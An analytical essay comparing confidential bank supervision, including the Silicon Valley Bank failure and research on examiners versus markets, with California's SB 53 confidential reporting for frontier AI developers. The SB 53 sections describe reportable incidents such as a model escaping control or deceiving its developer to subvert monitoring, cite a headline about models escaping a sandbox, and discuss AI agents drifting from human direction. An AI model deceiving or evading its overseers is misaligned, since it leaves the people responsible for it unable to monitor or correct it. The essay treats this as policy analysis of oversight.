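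Leaking confidential bank information can be a crime. Federal law makes it an offense for a bank examiner to reveal borrowers' names without permission. The OCC's current rule also suggests that anyone who discloses its non-public information without authority may be prosecuted under a general statute against stealing government property. The OCC (2026) has proposed deleting that warning because only the Justice Department can bring such a case, recent court decisions have made these cases harder to bring, and the threat has discouraged banks from making disclosures that the law allows. The OCC could still refer leaks to prosecutors, but it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances".

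### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

The OCC gives two main reasons for confidentiality. The first is candor. Prescott argues that banks hide bad news if the supervisor will publish it, and the OCC adds that examiners may also soften their criticism if they know it could frighten away a bank's customers. The second is the risk of a bank run. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once, and a published score of 4 might cause them to do so.

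The fear of runs does not apply well to AI. A developer's customers might cancel their contracts after a bad report, but they have no savings at risk and less reason to rush to leave before others do. A lawmaker who copied the secrecy of bank supervision for AI would have to justify it by the need to encourage candor and protect trade secrets and security.

Some objections come from the industry. Banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out, so a bank that thinks its examiner is wrong has to argue in private. One commenter on the August rule complained that heavy use of MRAs had moved policy out of public rulemaking and into private supervision, one institution at a time. *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, an older guide in the Federal Reserve publication Community Banking Connections, shows that the rules have denied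 access to potential buyers, private litigants, and insurers that cover a bank's directors against lawsuits. They have money at stake and would read an examination report more closely than most journalists would.

The OCC now believes that its own rules give confidentiality too much weight and make the agency harder to hold to account, because the public cannot see how it supervises banks.

The same agencies already publish part of each examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, which grades how well a bank serves its whole community, including poorer neighborhoods. This is a weak precedent for publishing CAMELS ratings, since depositors are unlikely to run from a bank because it lends too little in some parts of town. It may be a better precedent for AI, because a published grade for human oversight would also be unlikely to start a run.

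### Whom the 2026 proposals would let in

In 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information more widely. The FDIC's board approved its proposal on June 25, and the OCC followed on August 3. Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026) explains that a bank under the current rule generally needs the FDIC's approval before it gives confidential information to certain third parties. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) had already dropped its approval requirement for sharing with consultants and other service providers.

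Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) sets the two plans side by side. The main recipients and conditions are these:

| Recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | No confidentiality agreement | No confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers | US companies with a contract, a business need and a confidentiality agreement; the bank keeps a log | Confidentiality agreement |
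| Candidates for top jobs | One at a time per opening, with the board's approval and a confidentiality agreement | After a job offer, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Merger partners | During good-faith talks, with a confidentiality agreement and a limit on the number of partners | Confidentiality agreement; at most three partners in five years, unless there is a signed deal |
| Majority shareholders | Not on the list, but the OCC asked for comments | Confidentiality agreement |
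| Trade associations and other nonprofits | For pooling anonymized data, or for advocacy, over no more than three months | Not on the list |

Some of the new readers would have strong reasons to look for problems, even though none of this makes the information public. A company about to buy Wexcombe would want to know whether a person had ever reviewed the loans it was acquiring.

Sharing reports with merger partners could also cause a private version of the unraveling that Prescott and Slivinski described for published ratings, because a bidder will have doubts about any bank that refuses to show its report. The OCC has seen a related danger with service providers and asked for comments on whether its safeguards would stop these providers from demanding CSI as a condition of doing business.

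The OCC's plan for old records would benefit outsiders most directly. The OCC would release records at least 25 years old on request, unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold them, such as the need to protect personal details. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left, the criticisms will no longer apply, and disclosure will not make today's bankers less frank. A report from the 2008 financial crisis would become available in 2033, and until then it would stay confidential even if the bank had failed. Release after 25 years would help historians but would be too late for detecting drift. The FDIC's proposal would let banks disclose confidential information once it is 25 years old.

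Neither proposal was final by early December 2026. The FDIC extended its comment deadline from August 31 to October 5 in its *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026), and comments on the OCC's proposal also closed on October 5.

### Keeping the files safe

Sensitive information can be stolen from the regulator that collects it. In 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information in a cyber incident. The three agencies issued their joint statement more than a year later, on July 16, 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

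Under that statement, a bank's management identifies material it considers highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026) gives as examples network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which authorized hackers probe a bank's defenses. The agencies then decide whether the material needs extra protection. Examiners might read it at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) adds that the agencies must still have access to the material at all times during an examination. A bank can therefore influence where examiners read a document, but it cannot withhold the document by labeling it highly sensitive.

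When examiners read documents on site, their agency keeps fewer copies that could be stolen, but it also has less to compare across banks or to show a second examiner who might notice what the first one missed.

The agencies also promised to tell banks about a potential or confirmed material breach involving CSI within 72 hours, subject to legal restrictions. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) notes that a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches to regulators within 36 hours, but nobody can enforce the agencies' promise.

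### What the public gets in totals

The agencies publish figures about banks as a group. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported in June that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest supervision report, up sharply from 2024. In between, the Federal Reserve had loosened the test so that a large bank with one deficient grade out of three could still count as well managed. The public cannot tell how much of the increase came from changes at the banks and how much from the looser test. An official with the individual files could work this out by regrading the 2024 banks under the new test.

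The total also does not show which banks make up the other 20%. Similarly, the FDIC publishes a quarterly count of "problem" banks, those with a composite of 4 or 5, but does not name them. Wexcombe would not be included in either figure because it is too small for the first and has a composite of 2.

### What an AI regulator would lack

Wexcombe's examiners could find its drift because Congress gave them the necessary powers. A new AI agency would have few of these powers unless legislators wrote them into law.

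Resident examiners are probably the most valuable for detecting drift, since people who spend all year inside a firm can notice that a meeting has stopped happening or that approvals have become quicker. To supervise this way, an AI agency would need a legal right of entry, the right to see any document it asked for, and staff who understood the work. Under SB 53, state officials receive summaries written by developers, who choose what to include, whereas a bank examiner can ask for the logs behind a summary.

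Ratings would be the hardest feature to copy. A CAMELS score matters because it affects deposit insurance and permission to merge, both of which banks need. An AI developer needs no such insurance, and a bad grade from its regulator would have little effect on it until a law made something depend on the grade, such as the right to release a new model.

The secrecy laws that protect bank supervision would not automatically cover AI either. The Freedom of Information Act's eighth exemption covers only financial institutions, so a federal AI agency would have to rely on other exemptions, chiefly the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency also could not count on courts to extend the bank examination privilege to AI. A firm deciding how much to tell the agency would know that its information had weaker protection than a bank's.

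Bank supervision already reaches some technology companies. The Bank Service Company Act gives the OCC authority to examine certain firms that perform services for banks, and an AI company that processed loans for Wexcombe might be one of them. The examiners could then look at how its agents handled those loans, but the act gives them no general authority to ask who is directing the rest of the company.

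## Who notices a failing bank first

Bank examiners can read files that outsiders never see, but they may not notice trouble first. Banking is the best field in which to check this, because examiners score each bank in confidence while investors publicly price the shares and bonds of the larger ones every trading day. Economists with access to the confidential scores have compared them with market prices since the 1980s, and bank failures have periodically shown which were more accurate.

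Examiners' scores and share prices measure slightly different things. Shareholders gain when a bank's risks pay off, whereas examiners, like bondholders, care mainly about whether it will fail. A profitable gamble can please shareholders and worry examiners without either group misjudging the bank.

### What examiners know that investors do not

The first comparisons suggested that examinations of big banks added little to the information already available from markets. *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 1998) describes two of them. Eric Hirschhorn found that examiners' ratings of the 15 largest American banks moved with the banks' stock returns between 1979 and 1987, but that past ratings did not help to predict later returns. Thomas Cargill studied the interest rates that 58 banks paid on large deposits in the mid-1980s and found that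 the ratings explained almost nothing beyond what market measures of risk did.

DeYoung and colleagues thought these tests too crude, because a rating mixes public and private information. If a bank's published accounts are very bad, investors learn little from a secret rating of 4. To find out whether examiners knew anything beyond the accounts, the economists tried to remove the public part from the ratings.

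They took 3,992 examinations of 1,079 national banks between 1986 and 1995 and built a statistical model that guesses each rating from the bank's size, profits, debt, bad loans and exposure to interest rates. The model's most likely rating was the true one 79% of the time. They then defined the examiners' private news as

private news = actual rating − (1×P₁ + 2×P₂ + 3×P₃ + 4×P₄ + 5×P₅)

where P₁ is the probability that the model gives to a rating of 1, P₂ to a rating of 2, and so on. Suppose a bank's accounts imply a 10% chance of a 1, a 60% chance of a 2 and a 30% chance of a 3. The expected rating is 2.2. If examiners give the bank a 3, they have presumably seen something worth 0.8 of a point that is not in the accounts. High scores are bad, so a positive number means bad news.

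They measured the public's opinion by the extra interest that investors demanded from 1989 to 1995 for holding bonds issued by 61 companies that owned these banks. They chose subordinated bonds, whose holders are among the last lenders repaid in a failure and so worry about much the same thing as examiners.

Risk premiums were higher when examiners had bad private news. An increase of one standard deviation in bad news, a typical amount of variation between companies, was associated with about 0.28 percentage points more interest in the same quarter, or 13% of the average premium. That alone does not show who knew first, because investors might have found the problem before the examiners did. Better evidence that examiners knew first is that bad news up to 120 days old also predicted rises in the premium up to nine months ahead. Good news did not predict changes in the premium, probably because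 managers announce it as soon as they can.

These were large companies that many analysts followed. DeYoung and colleagues conjecture that examiners have a bigger advantage at small banks, which few investors study, but they did not test this. The journal version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung 2001), keeps the main result and adds that investors also price in the action they expect regulators to take. The 1998 draft found almost no sign of this. Those expectations make it harder to infer the size of the examiners' advantage from prices, because a bond can hold its value when investors learn of a problem and expect the regulator to fix it.

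### What investors notice sooner

Markets have done better on the broader question of how a bank will perform. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) examined whether supervisors' judgments help forecast the later judgments of investors and bond rating agencies, and vice versa. They studied 184 bank holding companies between 1989 and 1992. Supervisors and rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. The assessments of supervisors and the stock market were much less closely related.

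According to DeYoung and colleagues, changes in supervisors' ratings explained only 4.1% of the variation in bond ratings that the agencies' own past ratings did not explain. For measures of shareholders' opinion, such as stock returns, the figure was 1.6%.

Supervisors were generally less accurate than either the stock or the bond market at predicting changes in bank performance. The draft of the same paper, *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 1998), adds that supervisors may have been more accurate when their inspections were recent, and that differing incentives may explain part of the gap. The sample covers only four years, which included a recession, so the findings may not apply to calmer times.

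Jose Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the prices of a banking company's securities signaled changes in its confidential supervisory rating up to a year before they happened. Investors could therefore have learned about a bank's general direction earlier than examiners, while examiners learned about particular bad loans earlier. Investors also revise prices daily, while examiners revise a rating perhaps once a year.

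Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, measured how much that delay matters. (The rating had no S until 1997 because examiners scored only five components.) They compared how well the latest confidential rating and a statistical model using public accounts separated banks that later failed from those that survived. A fresh rating did better, according to DeYoung and colleagues' account of the later journal version. If examiners had not visited for more than two quarters, the model usually did better because it could produce a new estimate for every bank every quarter.

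Outdated ratings are also less reliable at the banks where they do the most harm. DeYoung and colleagues cite a study by John O'Keefe and Drew Dahl, who found that ratings became less reliable with age at banks whose finances were deteriorating, but not at banks that were improving.

If a rating is useful for roughly six months, a bank examined every 12 months has a stale rating half the time, and a bank examined every 18 months has one two-thirds of the time. That makes the agencies' September 2026 decision to let more banks wait 18 months look worse. Cole and Gunther's evidence is three decades old, though, and regulators can run a model like theirs themselves between visits, as Cole and Gunther recommended they do to complement examinations.

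The public accounts also depend partly on the examiners. When examiners find a bad loan, they can require the bank to record it, and the loss then appears in the next published figures. Comparing a secret rating with public accounts therefore understates what examiners contribute, because they are responsible for some of the accounts' accuracy.

### The same bank under two examiners

A secret rating also depends on who gives it. Under US law, state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the examiners choose who comes next. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators*. If ratings change with the examiner, the bank's condition is unlikely to be the cause. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets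 and ratings of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State examiners partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often when their turn came to examine the banks. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners, which fits the idea that examiners influence what banks report.

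The economists needed confidential ratings to discover this. If the ratings had been public, outsiders could have noticed that some banks' scores fell and rose on a timetable. The study does not show which side was right about any given bank, and a system in which every examiner is harsh would also be bad. But for years, two examiners with the same powers and rules reached different ratings, and customers could not know whether their bank had received the harsher or the more lenient one.

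### What happened when orders became public

Before 1989, American bank regulators could keep even their formal enforcement orders secret. A law passed that year in response to the savings and loan crisis required them to publish the orders (Kleymenova and Tomy 2019, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*). The change gives researchers a rare chance to compare how supervisors behave with and without public scrutiny.

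*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares bank enforcement orders from the years when they were kept secret with later, published ones. After publication began, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could observe. The orders also became longer and more complex, and contained more boilerplate.

The 1989 law also made many other changes, including to the penalties available to regulators, so publication may not explain the whole effect. Kleymenova and Tomy's second comparison helps separate out the role of publication, because the law applied everywhere but newspapers reached some places more than others. Regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties with higher news circulation.

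Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a digest of several unrelated papers, cites a 2020 draft that found banks under an order were 36% to 45% more likely to fail once orders were made public than when they were secret, because depositors withdrew their money. The banks also failed nearly nine months earlier.

Closing a hopeless bank nine months sooner can save money, but some of these banks might have recovered if the orders had stayed confidential. Depositors evidently read the news, and Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that most of the money they withdrew went to neighboring banks. Deposits came back in the years after regulators ended the order.

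The shift toward publicly observable signals could make it harder to catch poor management early. Anyone can see a bank's capital fall, but outsiders can't see that its risk committee has stopped asking questions. A regulator who expects to defend every order in public therefore has a reason to wait for the capital to fall.

Stress tests are the other large experiment in publication. In 2009, regulators published how much more capital each tested bank would need. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices responded and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but learned the size of the shortfalls from the results. Critics of publication worry that banks will arrange their affairs to pass the test. A test can also be designed around the wrong danger. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed interest rates close to zero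 while actual rates were rising fast. Those rising rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank, which was not due to take its first such test until 2024.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money and deposited it. Most of the deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so the customers stood to lose money if the bank failed. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, whose market value falls when interest rates rise. That does no immediate damage if a bank can hold its bonds until they mature, but if depositors want their money back sooner, the bank has to sell at a loss.

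The Federal Reserve supervised the bank through its San Francisco branch, together with a California agency. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, and the Federal Reserve soon published a review of its own supervision. It also released examiners' letters that are normally confidential, explaining that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy. In the table below, the examiners' side comes from this review, and the figures for bond losses come from the bank's published reports.

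| Date | What examiners knew or had written | What the public could see | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to May 2021 | Letters criticize risk management, but every score stays at 1 or 2 | Rapid growth and strong profits | Nobody forced a change |
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, including unrealistic stress assumptions | Nothing about the findings | Staff postponed the annual rating to gather more evidence |
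| May 2022 | Three urgent findings, on the board, the risk program and internal audit | Nothing about the findings | The bank hired new risk officers |
| June 2022 | An internal report lists the bank among those with the largest bond losses relative to capital | The losses, in the bank's quarterly accounts | Nobody |
| August 2022 | Scores for management and for the bank overall fall from 2 to 3 | Nothing about the scores | Examiners planned an informal agreement |
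| September to December 2022 | The bank's own stress tests show shortfalls of billions; examiners call its interest rate model unreliable | Bond losses of about $16 billion, roughly equal to shareholders' equity | Examiners issued one finding on interest rates and planned another downgrade |
| January and February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's governors and name the bank as an example | A few investors' warnings; the annual report | Some investors bet against the shares |
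| March 8 to 10, 2023 | The informal agreement is still a draft | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital | Depositors ran, and regulators closed the bank |

#### The examiners' head start

Examiners knew about the weak management years before the public did. In March 2019 they told the bank that it still needed to make "significant efforts" to bring its risk management up to standard. A year later they described a risk department that lacked the authority, tools and staff to do its job. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they kept the management score at 2 anyway, because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused any losses. Examiners would have been just as lenient with Wexcombe National Bank, which had unread loan approvals and rising profits.

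Examiners seem to have known more than the bank's full board about its breaches of an interest-rate risk limit. The limit capped how much the bank's long-run value could fall if rates rose, and the bank had breached it on and off since 2017. Examiners saw the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. The bank reported them to a board committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew.

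In April 2022, the bank dealt with the problem by assuming that its depositors would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. In October it similarly made two changes to its liquidity stress test method, which cut the cash it calculated it would need over 30 days by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Readers of the published accounts could not have detected the April or October changes. Supervisors knew of the October changes and planned to evaluate them in a 2023 review.

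The bank gave its supervisors embarrassing numbers month after month, which is some evidence that confidentiality helps candor. Nobody can tell how much it would have recorded if it had expected the numbers to be published. But lack of information was not the main reason the supervisors failed.

#### Why they waited

In the autumn of 2021 a new team at the San Francisco branch considered marking the bank's governance as deficient. Colleagues there and at the Board in Washington decided the case was not ready, because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The Federal Reserve traces the hesitation partly to staff's sense that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. No written policy required this shift. Staff had picked up the impression from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior, and they responded by collecting more evidence.

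The first downgrade, in August 2022, should have led to an informal agreement requiring the bank to fix its governance and liquidity planning. When the bank failed almost seven months later, several offices were still passing around a draft of the agreement. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review reports that the bank by then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

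Some of the failure was misjudgment. In the August letter, supervisors downgraded the bank's liquidity score only from 1 to 2, which still meant satisfactory, and described its cash position as sufficient. Two weeks later, the bank's own test showed it would be roughly $18 billion short after 30 days of stress. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of this as an "operational" shortfall, although the shortfall apparently broke a liquidity rule that had applied since July. Examiners had noted the concentration of uninsured deposits in November 2021 but never grasped how quickly those depositors could leave together.

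Staffing also played a part. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew rapidly. One examiner might have two or three weeks to cover interest rates, the bond portfolio and liquidity. Staff in Washington checked the San Francisco branch's work, also in secret, and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022.

The bank's chief executive had been on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors since 2019, which critics would cite as a sign of regulatory capture. The reviewers found no evidence of unethical behavior by supervisors, and the kind of delay they describe can happen without corruption. But the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct. Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, requested the review, and one of the four main findings blames policies from before he took office.

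A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead blamed examiners for scattering their findings without setting priorities or focusing on the financial risks that sank the bank. The open findings give this some support. More than a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data and security, and only one, issued in November 2022, concerned interest rates.

The two criticisms are compatible. Examiners wrote too much about secondary problems and failed to enforce what they had written about the board and liquidity. The August 2026 rule that limits findings to material financial harm addresses the first failure but not the second. The Federal Reserve itself judged poor oversight by the directors to be a direct cause of the collapse, and examiners had raised it in their letters well before it showed in the accounts.

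#### The public's late and sudden reaction

The bond losses were visible on the bank's balance sheet, which gave the market value of its long-term bonds beside the value at which it carried them. In January 2023 the investor William Martin, who was betting against the shares, pointed out on Twitter that the losses exceeded the bank's tangible common equity, a strict measure of shareholders' money. The writer Byrne Hobart made a similar point in February in his newsletter, *The Diff*.

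Federal Reserve staff had spotted the losses about seven months before Martin's warning, in a June 2022 report that ranked banks by unrealized losses relative to capital. All the banks ranked above Silicon Valley Bank were smaller, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The Federal Reserve's regular public report on banks that November was milder, calling their condition generally sound, though it included a box on how rising rates were reducing the value of their bonds. On February 14, 2023, the governors received a briefing, for information only, that described banks with large unrealized losses as facing "significant safety and soundness risks" and used Silicon Valley Bank as an example.

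Most depositors paid no attention until March 8, when the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together equaled about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

These depositors did not judge the bank independently. Many were companies with the same investors, and they talked to one another and used the same social media. For months these connections did little to spread the bad news, and then they spread it to nearly everyone in a day. Outsiders who react this way can punish a bank, but they leave no time to fix its problems.

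Earlier publication might have helped. If depositors had learned in August 2022 that the bank's management score was 3, some would probably have moved their money gradually, and its directors would have faced questions they could not have answered by changing an assumption. But publication might instead have set off the run that August. Kleymenova and Tomy's evidence that published orders hasten failures makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

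### How far secrecy was to blame

In these studies and the 2023 failure, who noticed first depended on the kind of problem. Examiners were months ahead of markets on bad news that a bank had kept out of its accounts, and years ahead on weak management at Silicon Valley Bank. Markets were usually ahead on a bank's overall performance, unless examiners had just visited. Information on bond losses was available to both by mid-2022. Federal Reserve staff flagged the losses first, but neither group acted effectively.

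Examiners more clearly lacked the will to act than the ability to see problems, and this was not limited to one bank. The Federal Reserve quotes its inspector general, who had studied earlier failures, as finding that examiners in many cases eventually decided to act, but "that conclusion came too late to reverse the bank's deteriorating condition."

Secrecy seems to have made it easier for supervisors to delay action. Outsiders could not ask why a bank with three urgent findings against its board and controls still had no order against it, and the 1989 change suggests that supervisors act faster when outsiders can question them. Any estimate of how much faster they would have acted in San Francisco is a guess, and the delay there also had causes that publicity might not have affected, such as the need for several offices to agree.

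This record is biased against confidential supervision. When examiners privately persuade a bank to fix its problems, the bank doesn't fail and nobody publishes a review. The inspector general investigates banks that collapsed, so the cases available for study are mostly those where supervisors acted too slowly.

### Why AI companies may be different

Economists could run these comparisons because bonds gave them a daily public price that falls when a bank becomes less safe. No market price tracks an AI developer's safety in the same way. Its share price, if it has one, reflects expected profits, and the price of its debt reflects whether it is likely to repay lenders. Both prices might barely move if the company's AI agents began approving one another's work, because most of the harm may fall on people outside the company who don't hold its shares or bonds.

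Bank examiners also have a long record to check their scores against. More than a thousand American banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, so Cole and Gunther could measure how quickly a rating goes out of date. Nobody has a comparable dated list of AI developers that drifted from human direction. An agency that rated AI developers, or a critic of its ratings, could therefore be wrong for years without knowing it.

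Public data on AI developers would also be weaker than public data on banks. Banks file accounts every quarter in a standard form, and examiners can require corrections. Before outsiders could build a version of Cole and Gunther's model for AI developers, the developers would all need to report the same information in the same format several times a year.

Banks are also useful to study because their failures are hard to hide. A badly run bank can eventually run out of money, and then everyone finds out, but a company that has drifted from human direction might stay profitable.

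## California's confidential reports on frontier AI

California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier AI developers to report in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. It also requires them to publish documents about how they manage risk.

SB 53 applies to very few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must report on the risks from their internal use of their own models. Larkfield trains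 no such model, so it does not have to file either kind of report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of an incident builds on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out at length. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

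- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

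Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents:

| Incident | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone without authority gains access to, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes | The resulting harm |
| Loss of control | Someone loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
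| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Deception is the only incident that a developer must report before any harm occurs. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. According to a September 2025 analysis by the privacy committee of the California Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm.

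Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count as a reportable incident. The statute limits this exclusion to deception, so a developer that lost control of a model during a test would still have to report it if someone died. Press accounts, including KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, have described the exclusion more broadly, as covering safety tests in general.

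### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, which may be a police force rather than Cal OES. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The state also encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the computing threshold.

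Both deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, not the day it happened.

Cal OES's reporting form has to cover four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The required report is enough to alert an emergency office, but a developer need not explain what caused the incident, how long the conditions behind it had lasted, or what it has changed since. The question about internal use is the most relevant to drift, because with enough reports, officials could see whether a growing share of incidents began inside the companies.

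Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Outsiders will also struggle to explain why an event qualifies as a reportable incident. A company whose network an AI agent has broken into may know what the agent did there, but not whether the agent deceived its developer in the process.

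### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, which includes having them write code, run experiments or check one another's work. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs Cal OES in writing. The statute does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule.

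This duty covers only summarizing assessments. Another part of the act pushes large developers to carry them out by requiring each to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely decides how often and how thoroughly it looks for such risks.

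The developer also decides what to tell the state. The act sets no minimum length for a summary, requires no particular measurements and does not require summaries to be comparable from one quarter to the next. It gives Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment.

Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know, and guard against unauthorized access. However, its duty to review reports covers only critical safety incidents. Nothing in the act requires anyone to read the summaries, though officials presumably do.

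### Reports by employees

Developers choose what goes into their own reports, so employees are an important check. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing, or use a contract to stop them from disclosing, information that they reasonably believe shows that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

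The employee may take this information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, although employees can use Cal OES's public channel.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This may be the act's most useful provision for addressing drift, because directors who would object to what is happening may not know about it.

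Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

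Critics object mainly to how few people qualify for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Assembly analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. An earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against parts of it.

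The criticism has some merit, because an ordinary engineer or an outside tester could easily be the first to notice drift. California's general whistleblower law reduces the problem by protecting other employees who report violations of SB 53. But those employees would need to know that what they saw was a violation, while covered employees can also report dangers that break no rule.

### Who may read the reports

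Reports under SB 53 can travel further than a bank's examination report, except for the summaries of internal use.

| Report | Who files | Who reads | Where it may go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report from a developer | Any frontier developer | Cal OES must review it | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies; pooled in a yearly report |
| Incident report from the public | Anyone | Cal OES may review it | The same, but in the yearly report only if Cal OES reviewed it |
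| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES personnel with a need to know | The act makes no provision for passing it on or pooling it |
| Employee report | Covered employees | The Attorney General, if the employee goes there | The same officials as an incident report; pooled in the Attorney General's own yearly report |

All these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption, and they said that publishing the reports could endanger people or hinder emergency responders. They didn't mention that companies may be more candid if their reports stay confidential, which would be the better argument for withholding internal-use summaries. If a company admitted in a summary that its engineers had stopped checking its agents' work, publishing it would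 embarrass the company but usually wouldn't help an attacker much.

The exemption is also narrower than the rules on confidential supervisory information. A bank cannot publish its examiners' findings, but SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own incident report or summary. A developer could publish a reassuring summary to impress customers, but readers could not check whether it was complete.

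The statute allows the state to share incident reports with legislators and the governor but doesn't require it to, although CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organization, reported that the state would share them with those officials instead of the public. Before passing on a report, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Legislators therefore can't count on seeing a report that might persuade them to change the law.

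The public will get at most an annual report. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The State of California's register of required agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first one as due on January 1, 2027.

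Because the law covers only a handful of developers, the report could be hard to anonymize unless it contains very little. If it listed no incidents, readers would not be able to tell whether none had occurred, developers had missed them, the ones they found fell below the reporting threshold, or developers had failed to report them.

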